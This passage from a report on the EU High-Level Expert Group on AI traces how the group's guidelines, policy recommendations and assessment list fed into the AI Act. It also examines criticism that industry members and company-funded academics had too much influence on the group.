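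The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wrote in *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) that both of the group's main documents had influenced the White Paper. As a member that approved of the result, it had an interest in saying so, just as Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had reason to be bitter about proposals of theirs that were not adopted. The two accounts are compatible, since the Commission kept the risk-based approach and the idea of advance checks but dropped the ethics professorships.

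### The AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal reportedly used five of the seven requirements. The final AI Act lists all seven in recital 27 of its preamble, as "non-binding ethical principles" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). Under recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Ethics Guidelines into account (datenrecht.ch, text of the Act). Recitals explain a law but do not create duties. Both recitals refer to the Ethics Guidelines, which Boujemaa coordinated, and not to the policy recommendations that O'Sullivan coordinated.

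The Act's structure is nevertheless close to the Policy Recommendations. Its four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), with stricter rules at each higher level, resemble the group's "risk classes" more than the White Paper's division into two. The resemblance does not prove influence, because EU lawmakers already used risk to decide how strictly to regulate other products.

The four areas that Metzinger and Bergmann had marked out fared differently:

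| Area | Policy Recommendations, 2019 | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Ban on mass-scale scoring | Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Biometric identification | No unjustified tracking, identification or profiling | Ban on some uses, including live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
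| AI that hides what it is | Mandatory disclosure | Duty to inform people, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Monitor and restrict development | Not covered, since the Act exempts military uses |

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but they have not ended disputes over what is banned. Respondents to the Commission's consultation on them wanted clearer guidance on social scoring, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and found the terms "manipulation" and "significant harm" ambiguous, according to Diritto Bancario's *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate e definzione sistemi* (2025). A list of red lines in the Ethics Guidelines would have raised similar disputes, with no courts or regulators to settle them.

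In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, as reported in MLex's *EU's simplified AI rulebook creates 'dangerous loopholes,' consumer group warns*. Agustín Reyna, who heads BEUC, Pachl's organisation when she sat on the expert group, objected in BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* that the Omnibus removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed the Commission to weaken other safeguards later. His complaint concerns which systems the Act covers, not its list of banned practices.

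### The assessment list

The group's other lasting product was the checklist. Over 300 organisations had expressed interest in testing it by the time the trial began on 26 June 2019, according to the Commission announcement in AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing as new policy recommendations* (2019). They could comment through an online survey until 1 December, and the group planned detailed interviews with companies and public bodies. The group had meant to finish revising the checklist in early 2020 but released the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), on 17 July.

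O'Sullivan is more visibly connected with ALTAI than with any single sentence of the Policy Recommendations. His slides link to a web version of it on the site of the Insight Centre, the research centre he founded at Cork. An organisation can work through the questions there by itself. Using the list is voluntary, unlike the mandatory assessment that the group had asked lawmakers to consider.

### What O'Sullivan has said

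O'Sullivan's public remarks about the group are few and mostly descriptive. When the Ethics Guidelines came out in April 2019, University College Cork's *EU launches next steps in building trust in Artificial Intelligence* quoted him calling the process "comprehensive and intensive" and the result "unique in the world". He thought the guidelines were distinctive in moving from fundamental rights to four principles, then to seven requirements, and finally to a practical list of questions. In this official launch statement, he did not mention the disputes that other members were describing to journalists that week.

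His later slides are similar in tone. One matches the seven requirements with articles of the EU's data protection law, pairing human oversight, for instance, with the right to have a person intervene in an automated decision. Von der Leyen's promise of AI legislation comes straight after the 33 recommendations. This order suggests that O'Sullivan saw the law as the next step after the group's work, but he does not explicitly connect the two.

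In these sources and the later ones below, O'Sullivan does not discuss the removal of the red lines, industry's influence in the group, or the group's influence on the AI Act. He may have done so elsewhere, but no such remark was found.

He has been more outspoken on other subjects, such as military AI. Insight Centre's *Insight Leadership* (2022) describes how he led an international team in unofficial talks on military AI between Chinese and American experts, which produced a draft code of conduct after two years. Irish Examiner's *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says* reports his evidence to the Irish parliament's committee on AI, in which he urged countries to agree on limits before military AI became too common to restrict. He said there was broad agreement about fully autonomous systems but less about semi-autonomous ones.

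In the same evidence, he complained that extreme risks, including a threat to humanity's existence, drew attention away from "clear and present dangers" such as racial and gender bias and the effects of social media on mental health. In November 2023, Silicon Republic's *Academics can be 'bridge' to ethical development, says AI expert* quoted him calling the emphasis on an existential threat "at best, irresponsible". He saw the real risks as climate change, global poverty and threats to human rights.

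Members who wanted to cut the passage on long-term risks from the Ethics Guidelines might have agreed with him. But he made these remarks years after that debate, so they are not evidence of which side he took.

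## Criticism of the group's makeup and of industry influence

About half the members of the AI HLEG came from business, and critics inside and outside the group said that this gave companies too much weight. In a 2019 Wired article, reposted as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), Metzinger said that too many of the experts came from industry or were aligned with it. The group's membership is public, but it is much harder to establish what difference the industry members made to its documents.

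### How many members came from business

In April 2019, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the 52 members, or 26 including those from trade associations. Three years later, EUobserver counted 26 business members out of 56. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, when he replied to a parliamentary question on the Commission's behalf (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022).

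| Count | Members | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 23 (44%), or 26 (50%) with trade associations | Not given | 10 | Not given |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 (46%) | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 (46%) | 17 | 6 | 4 |

The totals differ because members came and went. According to Breton, the Commission replaced members who left with candidates from a reserve list, if possible with someone of a similar background. DG CONNECT could also replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-society organisation, left early on, in October 2018. No official figure for the group's size exceeds 52, so EUobserver's 56 probably includes both some members who left and their replacements.

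The business figures depend partly on how each source classes trade associations. Klöver and Fanta add three of them. *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a 2020 working paper by Niklas and Dencik, reports that the Commission's register of expert groups has five "trade and business" bodies alongside 13 companies. Those 18 are well over half of the 29 organisations that held seats in their own name, but fewer than Breton's 23. If Breton's "industry" meant companies and trade associations, at least five more people from industry must have held seats as individuals.

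The 2019 count of ten civil-society members is harder to explain. The journalists may have combined civil society and public bodies, which also total ten in Breton's count.

Business had between 44% and 50% of the members on every count. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, published while Access Now had a seat in the group, is therefore wrong to say that the Commission appointed "a majority of business representatives". But business was the largest bloc, and its members outnumbered those from civil society by about four to one on the two later counts.

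### Who was missing, and the Commission's answers

Only four of the 52 members were experts in ethics, according to Klöver and Fanta, although the group's first task was to write ethics guidelines. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". Breton said the guidelines themselves also required knowledge of research, law, business and the practical use of AI. Smuha adds that the Commission already had a body of academic ethicists, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. A representative presented its statement on AI at the first meeting, and the AI HLEG built on it. The new group needed engineers and lawyers as well as philosophers to make the principles practical.

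This is a good reason for having many kinds of expert, but it does not explain the lack of an academic specialist in data protection, which Pachl called "remarkable" because AI depends so heavily on data. The Commission itself considered the subject relevant. Its call for applications had listed privacy and data protection among the useful fields, and Breton included data protection in the knowledge that the group required. Members from outside academia may have known the law well from practice, but apparently none of the group's 17 or more academics specialised in it.

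Pachl also complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: through its employee Markus Noga, who was a member of the group; through DIGITALEUROPE; and through the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The third tie matters most, since the chair was supposed to be neutral. Counting DIGITALEUROPE as a voice for SAP exaggerates the link, because it represented 65 large companies.

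EUobserver reported that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) got a seat on the expert group only when one of its member unions withdrew to make room for it. Its representative, Thiébaut Weber, was the group's only trade unionist, according to ETUC's *Workers voice in Commission report on artificial intelligence*. Weber told EUobserver that the selection was "not a democratic process at all" and that members did not know the criteria.

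The Commission had in fact published its criteria in the call. They included experience relevant to AI, good English and, for organisations, the seniority of the person they proposed. These criteria establish who is qualified, but they do not explain how officials chose 52 members from nearly 500 applicants, and Weber was right that the public cannot reconstruct that choice. The Commission promised only to aim for a balance between interests "as far as possible", taking into account the applications it received. Companies may simply have applied in greater numbers, but Breton's answer does not break down the applications by sector.

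EUobserver also reports, citing internal documents, that the Commission had originally planned to include more civil-society experts and fewer from companies. The newspaper does not give the planned numbers or say who changed them. The call was for up to 30 members, so the balance may have shifted when the Commission enlarged the group to 52. If so, the Commission could have used the extra seats to add civil-society members instead.

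Breton defended the number of companies by saying the Commission needed firms of different types and sizes from different sectors. A hospital supplier and a car maker do use AI differently, but consumers, workers, children and people with disabilities also have different interests, so the same reasoning would have justified more than six seats for civil society.

Smuha argues more convincingly that the group needed people who knew what a company could do, because the guidelines depended on companies applying them voluntarily. This argument works for the Ethics Guidelines but less well for the Policy Recommendations, because governments and EU institutions can impose rules on companies whether or not the companies helped to write them.

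In 2014, before the AI HLEG existed, ETUC and three other organisations said that industry dominated the Commission's expert groups, according to Statewatch's *EU expert groups dominated by corporate interest, say NGOs*. They asked for new rules on membership and secrecy. The Commission adopted new rules for all its expert groups in May 2016 and later set up the AI HLEG under them.

### Academics with company funding

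Only people who applied in a personal capacity had to declare their interests. A member who represented Google did so openly, so the Commission saw no conflict to declare. Personal-capacity members had to send DG CONNECT a new declaration if their circumstances changed, and the group had to record any conflict in writing, for example in its minutes.

EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil-society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, often worth millions of euros. Its examples include the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft, and the French institute Inria. It showed individual members' ties in an interactive chart. The article's text mentions neither O'Sullivan nor University College Cork.

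Two members had closer ties to technology companies than most. Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and Floridi declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles published while he was in the group. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded professorship in digital innovation at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020. He was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and he chaired a task force on AI there in which all three took part.

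Both denied having a conflict of interest. Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had played no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work. He also said that he had acted as an independent member.

The funding could have affected the group even if both men are right about themselves. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who has compared large technology companies' lobbying with that of tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change anyone's mind, but that academics who are critical of these companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. The people in such posts can be sincere, but their views are still more common in universities and on expert groups than they would otherwise be.

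But an institution's funding is a poor guide to how any one member behaved. Sabine Köszegi worked at the Technical University of Vienna, one of EUobserver's examples, but she was among the members who refused to copy a passage from Google's guidelines. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but it criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Excluding everyone with such ties might have removed some of the industry's critics as well as its supporters. It would also have been difficult. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who refused Google's money, told EUobserver that AI researchers can hardly avoid industry funding.

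The Commission could have settled part of the matter by publishing the declarations of interest, but it refused EUobserver's request for them because they contained personal data. In his answer, Breton says officials "scrutinised" the declarations to make sure personal-capacity members met the rule. He does not say whether anyone declared a tie to a company, or what kind of tie would have disqualified an applicant. Without that information, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether officials judged research funding from Google to be harmless or never considered it.

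### The argument over Google Docs

At one of its first meetings, the group had a heated discussion about whether to write its documents in Google Docs. One expert quoted anonymously by EUobserver "could not believe it" and thought the EU's expert group on AI was the one group that could not use Google Docs. The members eventually chose a different system, according to the article.

The European Commission's slides for October 2018 list Google Docs as "optional" and CircaBC, the Commission's own document-sharing system, as "mandatory", so members could still draft in Google Docs that autumn. Rapporteurs had to keep the latest version of each text on CircaBC, which, according to the slides, lacked some of Google's features. The group may have dropped Google Docs later, or the experts may have remembered the compromise as a clearer victory than it was.

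The members had reason to object, because their deliberations were confidential and Google had a representative among them. But nobody has alleged that Google used its software to read or influence the drafts. The episode is better evidence of the members' dependence on a company they were supposed to give advice about.

### Whether the membership decided the outcome

Many critics infer industry's influence on the documents directly from the number of business members. Access Now, for example, wrote that the imbalance "gave out-sized influence to industry concerns". Industry could have gained such influence in several ways, not all of which depend on how many members it had.

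A proposal needed a majority of the members, or 27 out of 52, so business could not have carried a vote by itself. It could have blocked a proposal only if all 26 of its members, counting the three trade associations, had opposed it. Without the associations, business would have had 23 votes, and the other 29 members could have outvoted it.

That calculation assumes that business members voted as a bloc, but they did not always agree. Bergmann, for example, counts as a business member but worked on the red lines with Metzinger. In any case, the group adopted the Ethics Guidelines by consensus.

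A large bloc has advantages even when nobody votes, because its members speak more often and a view shared by half the group can come to seem moderate. Drafting posts also matter, and Bonefeld-Dahl had two, while Pachl and Weber had one each. ETUC quoted Weber as saying that some industry representatives and "techno-(over)optimistic members" had pushed the group to underestimate the risks. His wording suggests that the optimists were not all from industry. He nevertheless called the result "a good basis" for European AI.

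By contrast, a threat to leave can work without a large bloc. Its force depends on how badly the group needs the people who might go. If Metzinger is right about the ultimatum over red lines, five company representatives might have made it as effectively as 23. The Commission wanted companies to adopt the guidelines voluntarily, and a public walkout by several large ones would have undermined that plan. The group could more easily do without a small organisation. AlgorithmWatch left without giving reasons in its notice, and the group still published its draft two months later.

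A more balanced membership might therefore have changed less than the critics hoped. Even with 15 business members instead of 23, the chair would have had to worry about a walkout. A rule requiring the group to vote on disputed passages and publish dissents would have weakened that threat more directly.

The Policy Recommendations also count against the view that membership decided everything. They called for a ban on mass-scale scoring less than three months after much the same group had dropped the red lines in the guidelines. The share of business members cannot explain both results. It may still explain why the chapter on regulation was weaker than Pachl wanted, since a bloc can weaken a text without controlling it.

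The red lines became "critical concerns" at some point before 18 December 2018. The rapporteurs were supposed to keep each new version on CircaBC, so better evidence of how the change happened may exist. Dated drafts with members' comments could show whether most members had already turned against the term "red lines" or whether the wording changed suddenly after an ultimatum. Persuasion would be the likelier explanation if many academics and civil-society members had asked in writing for softer language, but Metzinger's account would be much stronger if most members had wanted to keep the red lines.

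The High-Level Expert Group on AI's rules required DG CONNECT to make members' written submissions available, with exceptions, and allowed outsiders to request other documents under EU law. There is good testimony that industry representatives obtained particular changes, but little evidence that their numbers were the reason, at least until someone produces the drafts and members' comments.

### The expert bodies under the AI Act

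The AI Act separates independent experts from representatives of interests, whereas the Commission had combined them in the AI HLEG. Article 68 requires members of the Act's scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties quoted this rule in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), which cited Abdalla's research and warned that companies had spent years cultivating academics. The letter did not mention the AI HLEG, so the panel's rules may be unrelated to the earlier dispute. The Commission's draft rules also barred experts with financial or other interests in a provider, which the council welcomed in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The panel was to have 60 experts and start work in 2026, according to Zenner's *Europe's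 Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Companies and civil society were to give their views through a separate Advisory Forum. But in April 2026, seven months after applications closed, Access Now, BEUC, AlgorithmWatch and others complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the Commission had still not announced the forum's members. Accusations of industry influence have also continued despite the use of independent experts. The Commission appointed 13 of them to lead the drafting of a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and two campaign groups claimed that large technology companies had privileged access to the process, as CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports.
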